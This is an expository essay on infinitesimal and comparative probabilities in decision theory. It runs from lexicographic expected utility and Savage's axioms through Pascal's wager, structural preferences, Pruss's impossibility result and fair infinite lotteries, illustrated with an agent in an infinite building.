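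Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a similar rule from axioms about decision trees. The agent must have some behaviour in every finite tree, it must behave the same way at a decision point whether it faces the whole tree or only what remains of it, and its choices must depend only on the consequences available. These axioms imply that its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. The axioms don't require the agent to treat ε as tiny, so Hammond adds a "refinement" axiom: changing the real probabilities in a tree by infinitesimal amounts may rule out some of the acts the agent was willing to choose, but it may not add new ones.

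So Hammond assumes, rather than derives, that infinitesimals only break ties. This is reasonable if the point of infinitesimals is to repair the standard theory where it leaves too much open. Someone who thought that rare hypotheses deserved more weight would reject the refinement axiom.

### An act that pays something in every room

Blume and colleagues' theorem covers only finitely many states. With infinitely many rooms, standard expected utility can fail to distinguish an act from one that is better in every room.

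Suppose the agent has no reason to favour any room, and an act pays £1 in room 1, 50p in room 2, and in general £1/n in room n. For any number N, the real-valued probability that the agent's room number is above N is 1. The act pays less than £1/N in those rooms, so its expected value is at most £1/N. Since this is true for every N, the expected value is zero. The act therefore ties with receiving nothing, even though it pays something in every room.

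Infinitesimals break the tie. In the theory NAP, the agent calculates the average payment in the first n rooms, which is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n. For 1,000 rooms this is about three quarters of a penny. The average shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it is positive for every n, so the hyperreal number that represents the whole sequence is also positive, and the act is better than nothing.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the act is worth more than a £100 ticket on room 7, whose value is 100/H, where H is the infinite number of rooms. The same is true for any other finite prize on room 7. But the act is worth less than a penny paid for certain. None of these results depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

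Similar ties arise in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post with proofs developed jointly with Jingni Yang, argues that such ties are unavoidable in Savage's original framework. Savage counts every set of states as an event, and his axioms imply that any event can be split into parts in any proportion. A single state can't be split, so it must have probability zero. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can improve an act in every state by amounts that shrink towards zero, as with the rooms, without changing its expected utility.

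The post concludes that Savage's axioms are incompatible with strict dominance, which requires the agent to prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event of positive probability. For larger sets of states, the proof also needs the set-theoretic axiom of constructibility. Peter Wakker in 1993 and Maxwell Stinchcombe in 1997 had already found related failures. The post claims that strict dominance fails for every probability function that Savage's axioms allow.

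A commenter objected that the construction depends on giving up countable additivity, a rule under which a sequence of events of probability zero can't add up to an event of positive probability. The author agreed that the result doesn't hold under countable additivity, but replied that assuming it means giving up Savage's ambition to cover every set of states. *Savage Without Monotonicity* states the conditions explicitly. The tie also disappears if we add dominance as an axiom or suitably restrict the acts, consequences or states.

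The post presents its result as a problem for the argument that pressure towards coherent preferences would lead artificial agents to avoid dominated acts, though it calls its conclusions about AI speculative. It shows that Savage's axioms alone don't guarantee dominance. But dominance can fail only if the dominating act offers infinitely many different improvements over the other. If there are only finitely many, at least one must occur on an event of positive probability, so the dominating act has higher expected utility.

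Savage's sixth axiom keeps infinitesimal probabilities out of his theory. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome we can divide the states into finitely many events such that substituting that outcome for f or g on any one event leaves the preference unchanged. An agent that prefers a free £100 ticket on room 7 to nothing violates this. However we divide the rooms into finitely many groups, at least one group is infinite. If we replace the ticket's outcome with a £1 loss throughout that group, the agent should refuse the ticket, because it pays in at most one room and loses £1 in infinitely many.

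Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, tries to fix this by allowing infinitely many events in the division. This doesn't help with the rooms, because one of the events must contain room 7, and substituting a £1 loss on that event removes the prize and makes the ticket worse than nothing. The proof also relies on the false claim that only countably many hyperreal whole numbers lie below an infinite one.

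*Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (Cruz Sanchez, 2016) extends lexicographic expected utility to infinitely many states and levels, and lets the agent's attitude to risk vary between levels. Cruz Sanchez acknowledges that he assumes the lexicographic ordering of events instead of deriving it. His system also requires every event to divide into parts small enough not to affect a given preference, so "I am in room 7" can't be an event in it. The agent in the infinite building can calculate with infinitesimals, but none of these theorems shows that its preferences must take that form.

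### Infinite stakes

If the stakes are finite, a hypothesis with infinitesimal probability can decide a choice only when the acts' expected utilities are equal apart from infinitesimal differences. Without such a tie, it could still decide the choice if the stakes under it were infinite, or if the agent learned something that made its probability no longer infinitesimal.

Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, notes that a number other than zero is infinitesimal exactly when 1 divided by it is infinite. So for any infinitesimal probability, there is an infinite prize large enough to compensate for it. If the probability is ε, the contribution to expected utility depends on the size of the prize:

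| Prize | ε × prize | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000ε | infinitesimal |
| 1/√ε | √ε | infinitesimal |
| 5/ε | 5 | finite |
| 1/ε² | 1/ε | infinite |

Blaise Pascal argued that we should wager on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. If the agent's credence in God is a positive real number, the wager's expected value is infinite. If the credence is an infinitesimal ε, whether the wager is worth the stake depends on the size of the infinite reward. For a stake of 3 units, a reward of 5/ε justifies the wager, but a reward of 1/√ε does not.

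Hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals and infinite numbers, also fix a problem with using ∞ as the reward in Pascal's wager. Half of ∞ is still ∞, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager would seem as good as wagering for certain. If the reward is an infinite hyperreal number V, half of V is less than V, so wagering for certain is better. Molnar cites Frederik Herzberg's work on the wager as a reason to allow infinitesimal and infinite values in decision theory.

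But the arbitrariness of infinitesimals now has serious consequences. Doubling the infinitesimal part of every probability, as in Pruss's example, was harmless with finite prizes. But suppose the reward is 2/ε and wagering means giving up 3 units of utility. For an agent with credence ε in God, the reward has an expected value of 2, so the agent refuses, while an agent with credence 2ε gets an expected value of 4 and accepts. It's hard to see what evidence could show that either agent has the wrong infinitesimal. The agent also needs a particular infinite value for the reward, and calling it "infinite" doesn't specify one. So infinitesimals let us state Pascal's wager precisely, but don't settle whether to accept it.

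Infinite stakes can also arise outside religion. Molnar describes someone who wouldn't bet their life against a penny at any finite odds, but would if the odds in their favour were infinite. This person values their life infinitely more than a penny. If their life is worth 1/ε pence, where ε is infinitesimal, they would refuse the bet when the probability of death is one in a trillion and accept it when the probability is ε². Few people have these preferences, since most accept small but non-infinitesimal risks of death for minor conveniences.

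In Blume and colleagues' formulation of lexicographic expected utility, the weakened Archimedean property still applies within each state, so no prize in a state can be infinitely better than another. For an agent that satisfies their axioms, no outcome under a hypothesis of infinitesimal probability can outweigh an ordinary gain.

### Evidence that had probability zero

A rare hypothesis can also become important when the agent gets new evidence, but the evidence has to be of a special kind. Let h be a hypothesis with infinitesimal probability, and let e be evidence with an ordinary positive probability, so that P(e) is greater than 1/m for some whole number m. The probability of h and e together can't be greater than the probability of h, so:

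P(h given e) = P(h and e) / P(e) ≤ P(h) / P(e) < m × P(h)

Since P(h) is infinitesimal, it is smaller than 1/(mn) for every whole number n. So m × P(h) is smaller than 1/n for every n, and P(h given e) is still infinitesimal.

More evidence of the same kind still leaves the rare hypothesis with an infinitesimal probability. If each of finitely many observations has a positive real probability given the earlier ones, the combined evidence also has a positive real probability, so the same argument applies to it. A lexicographic system gives a similar result. If the first function gives the evidence positive probability, it remains first after updating and still gives the rare hypothesis probability zero.

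The argument fails when e has infinitesimal probability, because then there is no m. When the agent learns that it is in room 7 or room 8, its credence in room 7 rises from an infinitesimal ε to 1/2. But such evidence doesn't always make a hypothesis of infinitesimal probability credible. If the hypothesis has probability ε² and the evidence has probability ε, the hypothesis's new probability is at most ε.

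This makes ordinary errors important. Suppose the agent in the infinite building opens its door and sees the number 7. If one door in a thousand is faulty and shows 7 whatever its real number, the probability of seeing a 7 is slightly more than 1/1,000. The agent's credence that it is in room 7 is then less than 1,000ε, so the agent should be almost certain that the door is faulty.

Now suppose that one door in a hundred is faulty, but a faulty door is equally likely to show any number. The probability of seeing a 7 is now ε, and nearly all of that comes from the case where the agent is in room 7 and the door works. The agent's credence that it is in room 7 therefore rises to about 0.99. There are more faulty doors than before, but the agent can trust what it sees because the errors are spread over infinitely many numbers.

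So an agent can learn a rare hypothesis from observation only if nothing with a positive real probability would produce the same observation often enough. This condition is plausible in some idealised cases, such as reading the exact position of a dart. It's much less plausible for a real instrument, which has finitely many possible readings and some chance of showing each by mistake.

### Do exact ties ever occur?

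If stakes are finite and evidence is ordinary, rare hypotheses matter only in exact ties. One could object that such ties never happen, because the expected utilities of two real options depend on many uncertain quantities and would agree exactly only by an extraordinary coincidence. Even a difference of a trillionth of a penny outweighs every infinitesimal. Since ranking rare hypotheses also takes effort, an agent might do better to ignore them.

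This is a good objection for two unrelated options, such as two jobs or two investments. It doesn't work for plans that differ only in what the agent would do if something of probability zero happened. Those plans have the same consequences in every other case, so they tie by construction, and any mistake the agent makes about the other cases affects both plans equally.

Games contain many ties of this kind. Suppose a firm has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival stays out, the firm earns 2 and the rival earns nothing. If the rival enters, the firm can start a price war, which gives each −1, or share the market, which gives each 1.

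If the firm is certain that the rival will stay out, planning a price war and planning to share are both worth exactly 2. Under standard expected utility, it may therefore plan a price war, and a rival that expects one will stay out. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. But if the firm gives entry an infinitesimal probability ε, planning a price war is worth 2 − 3ε and planning to share is worth 2 − ε, so the firm should plan to share. A rival that realises this will enter, so an infinitesimal difference in expected utility reduces the firm's payoff from 2 to 1.

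The example also shows that the analysis of a game helps determine which hypotheses are rare. Entry had probability zero in the first equilibrium but is expected once the firm plans to share. Blume and colleagues make this point about games in general. A theorist therefore can't delete the unlikely moves in advance. Hammond adds that a player can't know that a strategy is best without considering what would happen if someone used an inferior one, which is supposed to have probability zero in an equilibrium.

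The objector could reply that a real firm would never be entirely certain about its rival. If it gave entry a probability of one in a million, sharing would also maximize its ordinary expected utility. I think this is right, and for a firm like this one, the infinitesimal is a convenient simplification. But game theorists can't always replace the infinitesimal with a small real probability, because the players in an equilibrium of this kind are certain of one another's strategies, and players who gave other strategies a positive real probability would not be.

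Games therefore provide a better reason to keep rare hypotheses than solitary decisions do. Hammond concedes that a theory of individual choice could leave out events of probability zero, since there are "no good reasons" to retain them. This concession seems too generous, because an individual can also face a tie between contingency plans and may have to commit to one before learning whether the contingency will happen. An agent that can wait can instead choose after the unexpected event, though it will then need a credence given evidence that had probability zero.

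### Structural preferences

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi introduced a theory for contingency plans in 2022, initially for games, partly so that experimenters could find out what players would believe after unexpected moves. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2026) gives it a basis in axioms. The theory starts with a finite collection of events that the agent might learn about and a probability function for each. It doesn't require the agent to have infinitesimal probabilities or to rank every pair of rare hypotheses.

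To compare two acts, we consider sequences of ordinary probability functions. Each function in a sequence must give every event in the collection a positive probability, and the functions' conditional probabilities must approach the agent's own. Siniscalchi calls such a sequence a perturbation. The agent prefers one act to another if, in every perturbation, the first act has a higher expected utility from some point on.

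His main example is a car manufacturer in the early 2000s that can research battery-powered cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. It is virtually certain that neither technology is viable. Suppose viable batteries would yield a profit of 100 and failed research would cost 1 after subsidies. If batteries are viable with probability p, researching them has an expected value of 100p − (1 − p). This approaches −1 as p approaches zero, so the firm prefers to do nothing. A larger profit wouldn't change this. But if the subsidy covers the whole cost, the expected value is 100p, which is positive for every p above zero, so the firm prefers to do the research.

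Siniscalchi calls an event like battery viability "implausible". An event is implausible if the agent prefers £10 for certain to a bet that pays an enormous prize if the event occurs and £9.99 if it doesn't, and would still do so however large the prize and however small the loss. Such an event has probability zero in the representation he derives, but it can still affect what the agent chooses beforehand, as it does when the subsidy is full.

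Structural preferences may not settle the choice between the two technologies. One perturbation might give battery viability the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and fuel-cell viability the squares of those numbers. Another might do the reverse. If the firm's conditional probabilities are consistent with both, neither research project is better in every perturbation. The firm isn't indifferent, because doubling the profit from batteries would not make it prefer them.

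In another version, the firm is certain that batteries are viable if fuel cells are, and gives fuel cells a 1/2 chance of being viable if batteries are. Battery viability must then be about twice as likely as fuel cell viability in every perturbation, however small both probabilities become. If the profits are equal and the subsidy is full, the firm prefers to research batteries.

A lexicographic system always ranks the two projects, even if the firm has no basis for comparing them. Siniscalchi's theory ranks them only where the firm's conditional beliefs support a ranking. This is an advantage for describing the firm's beliefs, but a firm with money for only one project still has to choose.

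Siniscalchi proves that structural preferences are, in a precise sense, the smallest departure from expected utility that still lets us infer the agent's beliefs after implausible events. The agent's preferences remain transitive and satisfy independence, but they need not rank every pair of acts. The Archimedean property holds once we set implausible events aside. Adding one more continuity axiom to these conditions gives exactly the structural preferences.

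The theory also treats coincidental ties differently from lexicographic expected utility. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails and has probability zero of landing on its edge. One bet wins £1 on heads and loses £1 on tails. The other wins £1 if the coin lands on its edge and loses nothing otherwise. Both bets have an expected value of zero at the ordinary level. An agent whose list gives heads and tails equal probability at every level, and gives the edge some probability at the second level, prefers the bet on the edge.

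Structural preferences don't rank these bets. In some perturbations, heads is slightly more likely than tails, which gives the first bet an advantage as large as the value of the bet on the edge. The tie depends on the coin being exactly fair, and the agent isn't sure enough of that to choose between the bets based on the edge. By contrast, the manufacturer's tie with a full subsidy doesn't depend on any exact probability. If neither technology is viable, the manufacturer gets nothing whether or not it does the research.

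The best answer to the objection about exact ties is that ties between contingency plans persist even if the agent's probabilities are slightly wrong, so the rare hypothesis is a good reason to choose one plan over the other. The objector is right that a tie between unrelated options would be a coincidence, and that a sensible agent shouldn't let a rare hypothesis settle it.

The drawback is that structural preferences don't always respect weak dominance. A rare hypothesis affects them only if the agent might learn something that would make it plausible. Suppose the agent in the infinite building might learn that it is in room 7 or room 8, and would then give each room probability 1/2. Every perturbation must eventually give room 7 a positive probability, so the agent prefers a free ticket on room 7 to nothing. If the agent will never learn anything about its room, some perturbations give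 room 7 probability zero throughout. The agent's preferences are then the same as under standard expected utility, so it has no reason to take the free ticket.

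## What can an agent decide with only a comparative ranking?

An agent that can only rank rare hypotheses by likelihood can still make some choices directly from that ranking. If it thinks room 7 is more likely than room 8, it should prefer a £100 ticket on room 7 to a £100 ticket on room 8. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* explains that de Finetti and Savage identified a judgement that one hypothesis is more likely than another with this kind of preference, whereas Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce thought the judgement was a separate state of mind that helps explain the preference.

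### Representing a ranking with numbers

De Finetti proposed five axioms that have become the usual requirements on a comparative ordering. The most important one here is additivity, which requires a comparison to stay the same when we add to both sides a possibility incompatible with each, or remove one that they share. A game-show contestant who thinks the car is more likely to be behind door 1 than door 2 must also think "door 1 or 3" more likely than "door 2 or 3".

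A probability function represents an ordering if it gives A at least as high a probability as B exactly when A is at least as likely as B. De Finetti conjectured that the five axioms guarantee such a function when there are finitely many possibilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959.

Their kind of counterexample needs five rooms. Give rooms 1 to 5 the weights 39, 9, 29, 20 and 60, and rank every group of rooms by its total weight. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 weigh 77, rooms 4 and 5 weigh 80, and no other group weighs between 77 and 80. Now reverse the order of these two groups and leave everything else alone. Transitivity still holds because the groups were neighbours in the ranking. Additivity still holds because no room lies outside both groups, so there is nothing to add to each side. The new ordering satisfies all five axioms and includes these comparisons:

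| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| Room 2 or 3 | Room 1 |
| Room 1 or 2 | Room 3 or 4 |
| Room 1 or 3 | Room 2 or 5 |
| Room 4 or 5 | Room 1, 2 or 3 |

Each column contains rooms 1, 2 and 3 twice and rooms 4 and 5 once. Any probability function would therefore give the two columns the same total, but to represent the ordering it would have to give each entry on the right a higher probability than its neighbour on the left. Dana Scott proved in 1964 that, in the finite case, if an ordering satisfies de Finetti's axioms and contains no such pair of columns, some probability function represents it.

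A trader could exploit the agent with this ordering. Suppose the agent holds four £1 tickets, one for each group on the left. It prefers each ticket on the right to its neighbour, so it should be willing to pay a little for each swap. After four swaps, its tickets pay exactly what the old ones did, whichever room it is in, and it has lost the four payments. Icard (2016), in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, proves more generally that an agent's preferred acts leave it systematically open to dominance if and only if no probability function, or set of probability functions, can represent its judgements. Because sets are allowed, the agent doesn't have to compare every pair of propositions.

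The swaps rely on two assumptions, that a ticket's value doesn't depend on which others the agent holds and that the agent will pay something to get what it strictly prefers. The second assumption fails for rare hypotheses, since an agent that prefers a ticket on room 7 to nothing still wouldn't pay a penny for it. But even without payments, the agent has made four trades it considered improvements and ended up with what it had at the start.

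No real-valued probability function represents a ranking on which infinitely many rooms are equally likely and each is more likely than a contradiction. But if the ranking comes from infinitesimal probabilities of the NAP kind, no finite set of swaps can guarantee a loss for an agent who follows it. Any finite list of comparisons from the ranking also holds under an ordinary probability function that treats the first n rooms as equally likely, for some large enough n. Swaps that are favorable under that function cannot together lose money in every room.

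### One unit on room 7 or three on room 8?

Suppose the agent ranks room 7 above room 8 and must choose between a ticket that pays 1 unit in room 7 and one that pays 3 units in room 8. If room 7 has probability 2ε and room 8 has probability ε, the tickets are worth 2ε and 3ε, so the agent should choose the room 8 ticket. If room 7 instead has probability 4ε, the agent should choose the room 7 ticket. Room 7 ranks above room 8 in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which ticket to choose.

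A ranking can settle some choices between unequal prizes. We can treat a ticket that pays 3 units as three tickets that pay 1 unit each. One act is then better than another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amount it is more likely. This test cannot rank the tickets on rooms 7 and 8, because the ticket on room 7 is more likely to pay at least 1 unit, but only the ticket on room 8 can pay 2 or more.

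The agent needs to know whether room 7 is more than three times as likely as room 8. It can work this out from its ranking if the ranking covers enough other possibilities. Suppose it considers rooms 8, 9 and 10 equally likely. Three units on room 8 are as good as one unit on each of the three rooms, so the agent only has to compare room 7 with "room 8, 9 or 10". DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, credits the principle behind this to H. Orri Stefánsson, who counts A as twice as likely as B if A consists of B and a separate part that is as likely as B. Elliott (2020), in *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism*, extends the approach to other ratios of whole numbers.

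If no other rooms are as likely as room 8, the agent can use a fair three-way draw that is independent of its location. It compares room 8 with "I am in room 7 and the draw is 1", which is a third as likely as room 7. Pruss, in *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, describes a similar way to measure the bias of a coin. If heads is more likely than rolling a number from 1 to 57 on a fair hundred-sided die but less likely than rolling a number from 1 to 58, the probability of heads is between 0.57 and 0.58.

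Pruss objects that a world might contain a single toss of a biased coin and no other chance events. A ranking of that world's events would leave out how biased the coin is. This is a good objection to the claim that objective chance consists only of comparisons. It matters less for an agent's credences, because the agent can compare the toss with rolls of a die whether or not a die exists.

### Choosing when the differences are very small

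The rooms in the infinite building are equally likely. Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, gives principles for choosing in such cases without infinitesimals. He starts with the choices an agent would make if there were only finitely many possibilities, and assumes the agent would then maximize expected utility.

His first attempt, Radical Superset Betterness, ranks one act above another if the first has the higher expected utility given some finite group of rooms and also given every larger finite group that contains those rooms. For example, a ticket on rooms 2 and 3 is better than a ticket on room 1 with an equal prize, because it has the higher expected utility given any finite group that contains all three rooms.

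Vallentyne rejects this version because of a case with shrinking prizes. One act gives 1 unit in room 1. The other gives 1/2 in room 2, 1/4 in room 3, 1/8 in room 4 and so on. The first act is better given any finite group of rooms that contains room 1, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and the second act's prizes add up to 1. He thinks the two acts are equally good.

His replacement, Superset Betterness, requires the lead to be at least k/n for every such group, where n is the number of rooms in the group and k is a fixed positive number. Since each room has probability 1/n given the group, this means that the differences between the two acts' prizes, added up over the rooms in the group, must total at least k. Three units on room 8 beat one unit on room 7 because the differences total 2. An act that pays £1/m in each room m beats a £100 ticket on room 7, although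 its prizes add up to more than £100 only after about 10^43 rooms.

NAP gives the same verdict in both of these cases, but not in the case of the shrinking prizes. There it ranks the prize in room 1 higher, because that act does better in every finite sample. Vallentyne's verdict depends on valuing infinitely many small prizes at their ordinary sum, which is natural, but a believer in infinitesimals does not have to accept it.

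Two simpler principles support many of Vallentyne's verdicts. One is dominance applied room by room. The other is that moving finitely many prizes between equally likely rooms does not change an act's value. Suppose one ticket covers room 1 and every multiple of 4, and another covers rooms 2 and 3 and every multiple of 4. Moving the first ticket's prize from room 1 to room 2 does not change the ticket's value, and the second ticket then dominates it.

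The restriction to finitely many moves is essential. A ticket on the multiples of 3 dominates a ticket on the multiples of 6, but with infinitely many moves the agent could turn the worse ticket into the better one by shifting the prize in room 6 to room 3, the one in room 12 to room 6, the one in room 18 to room 9, and so on.

Superset Betterness does not rank a ticket on the multiples of 3 against a ticket on the multiples of 19. Any finite group of rooms can be enlarged with more multiples of 3 or more multiples of 19, so whichever ticket is ahead in one group can be behind in a larger one. Vallentyne thinks this is correct, because the rooms could be equally likely whichever ticket was better. He imagines a ball that rolls along an endless line and stops at random in one of infinitely many equal intervals, one for each number. The ball is more likely to stop at a multiple of 3 than a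 multiple of 19 if the numbers are in their usual order, but less likely if each multiple of 3 swaps places with the corresponding multiple of 19.

When the agent knows the arrangement, Vallentyne lets it use only groups that form an unbroken stretch from the start of the line. This settles both of those cases, but not cases where the arrangement makes the lead alternate forever. For the agent in the building, the order of the room numbers matters only if it reflects how the agent came to be in its room. NAP would fill these gaps by choosing samples and an ultrafilter arbitrarily, but leaving them open seems better.

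These principles also apply to unequal probabilities, but the agent then needs to know the conditional probability of each room given a finite group of rooms. It might be able to derive its whole ranking from those conditional probabilities.

### Deriving the ranking from conditional probabilities

*Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) examines three proposals for when one proposition is less likely than another. All three use only real-valued probabilities and the logical relations between propositions.

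- Proper containment: A has a lower unconditional probability than B, or B is true in every case where A is true and in some others.
- Comparison given the disjunction: A has a lower probability than B given "A or B".
- Comparison given the symmetric difference: given that exactly one of A and B is true, it is less likely to be A than B.

Thong attributes the first and third proposals to de Finetti, and the first and second to Easwaran.

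We can distinguish the three proposals by adding one possibility to an example from Pruss. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it is in room 7 or room 8, and considers them equally likely. It might instead be in a cupboard or an attic, each of which is infinitely less likely than either room, but the cupboard is twice as likely as the attic. The table shows which of two hypotheses is more likely under each proposal.

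| Hypotheses | Proper containment | Given the disjunction | Given the symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard; attic | Neither | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| "Room 7 or cupboard"; room 7 | "Room 7 or cupboard" | Neither | "Room 7 or cupboard" |
| "Room 8 or cupboard"; room 7 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Proper containment cannot rank the cupboard against the attic because both have probability zero and neither contains the other. The disjunction test fails in the second row because room 7 has probability 1 given "room 7 or cupboard". An agent that used this test to choose between tickets would not prefer a ticket that also paid in the cupboard. The symmetric difference test excludes room 7, which the two hypotheses share, and compares only what is left.

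All three proposals get the last row wrong. Room 8 is exactly as likely as room 7, and "room 8 or cupboard" is more likely than room 8, so it should also be more likely than room 7. But rounding to real numbers removes the cupboard's contribution. Thong's own example is a fair draw of a number between 0 and 1. The interval from 0.8 to 0.9, including both endpoints, should be more likely than the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 without its upper endpoint, but none of the proposals gives this result.

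Thong suggests that one way to avoid the false verdicts is to treat a proposal as a sufficient but not necessary condition for A to be less likely than B. This leaves the last row open, so the agent needs something besides its conditional probabilities to fill it in.

We could instead count two hypotheses as equally likely whenever a test ranks neither above the other. Pruss shows that the symmetric difference test then violates transitivity. "Room 8 or cupboard" ties with room 7, which ties with room 8, but "room 8 or cupboard" ranks above room 8. The disjunction test keeps transitivity but violates additivity. "Room 7 or 8" ties with "somewhere in the building", even though "cupboard or attic", the difference between them, is more likely than a contradiction.

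Pruss also considers a more cautious version of the symmetric difference test, which leaves two hypotheses unranked when the original test ranks neither above the other. This version satisfies all the axioms except the one that requires every pair to be comparable. But it never ranks two different hypotheses as equally likely. If heads and tails have the same probability, it leaves them unranked, so no coin can count as fair.

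### Pruss's impossibility result

Pruss argues that no better proposal is available, given four assumptions:

- The rule produces an ordering from every conditional probability function.
- Each ordering is transitive.
- Each ordering ranks a hypothesis above any proper part of it. This follows from additivity and regularity.
- The rule is "canonical", which means that if we relabel the possibilities, the ordering changes only by the same relabelling.

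The last assumption requires the rule to use only the conditional probabilities. Without it, the result would be false, because every Popper function comes from some infinitesimal probability function by rounding, and we could rank hypotheses by that infinitesimal function. But many infinitesimal functions round to the same Popper function, and the conditional probabilities give no reason to choose one over another. Pruss compares picking one to stipulating that the right ordering is God's favourite.

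A simpler version of his argument uses a row of rooms, endless in both directions and numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Let "left" mean room 0 or below and "right" mean room 1 or above. Suppose the agent's conditional probabilities stay the same if we reverse the row or shift it by one room.

1. Reversing the row swaps left and right without changing any conditional probability. If a canonical rule makes either side at least as likely as the other, it must therefore make them equally likely.
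2. Moving everything one room to the right turns left into "room 1 or below" and right into "room 2 or above". The rule must make these equally likely too.
3. "Room 1 or below" contains left and one more room, so it is more likely than left. "Room 2 or above" is right with one room missing, so it is less likely than right. If left and right are equally likely, "room 1 or below" must therefore be more likely than "room 2 or above", which contradicts step 2.

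So the rule cannot rank left against right at all, and no such rule can produce an ordering that compares every pair.

Pruss proves this for a uniform spinner that picks a point on a circle. He uses conditional probabilities that stay the same when we rotate an event, as long as the condition covers both its old and new positions. He compares the half of the circle from 0° up to but not including 180° with the half from 180° up to but not including 360°. Instead of the one-room move, he shifts an infinite chain of points so that a single endpoint passes from one half to the other. The rule then cannot rank the two halves, though it seems obvious that they are equally likely.

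Someone could deny that the halves must be equally likely, and Pruss himself gives a reason to think that uniform spinners need not all have the same infinitesimal comparisons. If we spin once and double the angle, the result still looks uniform, but each angle can now come about in two ways, so it is twice as likely as before. He replies that the halves should be equally likely for at least one uniform spinner, and that that spinner's conditional probabilities should be symmetrical under rotation.

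That reply is persuasive if comparisons are objective facts about chance, which is Pruss's subject. The gap matters little to an agent making a choice, because it would have no preference between equal prizes on the two halves and would lose at most an infinitesimal amount of expected value whichever ticket it took. But if the agent considers the halves equally likely, that is a further opinion, which it must add to its conditional probabilities. Pruss lists this kind of combination as one possible solution, along with taking conditional comparisons ("A given B is at least as likely as C given D") as basic.

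### Does regularity count against fair infinite lotteries?

Some philosophers reject fair infinite lotteries because they violate countable additivity. DiBella examines this argument using rankings instead of numerical probabilities. For rankings, the counterpart of countable additivity is monotone continuity, which requires that if B is at least as likely as each hypothesis in a growing sequence, B is at least as likely as their union.

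Let B be "room 2 or above", and let the growing sequence be "room 1", "room 1 or 2", "room 1, 2 or 3" and so on. If the rooms are equally likely, B is at least as likely as each of these, because it contains more rooms. The union of the sequence is the whole building, so by monotone continuity B is at least as likely as the whole building. By additivity we can remove B from both sides, which makes a contradiction at least as likely as room 1. This violates what DiBella calls weak regularity, the principle that an impossible proposition is never at least as likely as a possible one. An agent that accepts weak regularity must therefore give up either monotone continuity or the fair lottery.

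DiBella shows that the same conflict arises for a dart that is equally likely to hit any point between 0 and 1. Statisticians routinely use such uniform distributions, and their standard real-valued form satisfies countable additivity. So anyone who rejects the infinite lottery for this reason should also reject the comparative ranking for the dart. DiBella doesn't say whether to reject both, but points out that the numerical distribution could remain a useful tool even if no rational agent's opinions matched it exactly.

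A defender of the lottery can reject monotone continuity. "Room 2 or above" is more likely than any finite group of rooms because it contains infinitely many, but that is no reason to think it at least as likely as the whole building, which also contains room 1.

The defender could also give up weak regularity, but DiBella has a good argument for it. Suppose a contradiction were at least as likely as room 7. By additivity, "not room 7" would be at least as likely as a certainty. The agent should then be certain that it is not in room 7, which means that room 7 was not a possibility for it. An agent might give "not room 7" credence 1 without being certain of it, but this counts against the argument only if equal credences imply equal confidence, which is the point in dispute. DiBella defends weak regularity only for comparisons that rationality requires, so the argument leaves open whether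 an agent is permitted to treat all the rooms as equally likely and still satisfy monotone continuity.

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued against weak regularity using the example of a fair coin tossed every second forever. Let X be the hypothesis that every toss lands heads, and Y the hypothesis that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. Each describes an endless run of heads, and we can match the tosses in one with the tosses in the other, so Williamson concludes that X and Y are equally likely. But Y covers two cases, X and "tails first, then heads forever", which are equally likely because the coin is fair. Since Y is no more likely than X alone, additivity implies that the other case is no more likely than a contradiction.

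DiBella replies that the matching step assumes that the probability of an event depends only on its intrinsic features and not on its relations to other events. Comparing tickets gives a more direct reason to reject that step. A £100 ticket on Y pays whenever a £100 ticket on X does, and also if the first toss is tails and the rest are heads. An agent that considered the tickets equally good would be ignoring the case in which only the ticket on Y pays. Matching the tosses one to one has the same flaw as moving infinitely many prizes, which turned a ticket on the multiples of 6 into a ticket on the multiples of 3.

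Giving up monotone continuity therefore looks like the best way to keep both the lottery and weak regularity, but it has another drawback. DiBella proved in 2018 that if an agent ranks the outcomes of such a lottery as equally likely, its comparisons within the cells of some partition must disagree with its overall comparison.

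## Can preferences within every cell of a partition contradict preferences overall?

An agent might know that it would accept a bet whichever floor of a building it learned it was on. If the building has finitely many floors, the agent can safely infer that it should accept the bet before learning anything. If there are infinitely many floors and the agent has no reason to favour any room, the same kind of inference can support both accepting a bet and refusing it.

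A probability function is conglomerable in a partition if the overall probability of every proposition lies within the range of its probabilities given the cells. For example, if an agent's credence in rain is between 0.2 and 0.4 given each day of the week, the agent's overall credence in rain should be between 0.2 and 0.4. De Finetti noticed in 1930 that conglomerability can fail when there are infinitely many cells.

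*Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (Dubins 1975) applies the idea to expected values. If a quantity has an expected value of at least zero given every cell, it should have an expected value of at least zero overall. When the quantity is the difference in utility between two acts, this condition requires an agent that finds one act at least as good as the other given every cell to find it at least as good overall.

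An agent's preferences conflict across partitions if it prefers one act to another given every cell of a partition but not overall. They also conflict if it prefers the first act given every cell of one partition and the second given every cell of another partition.

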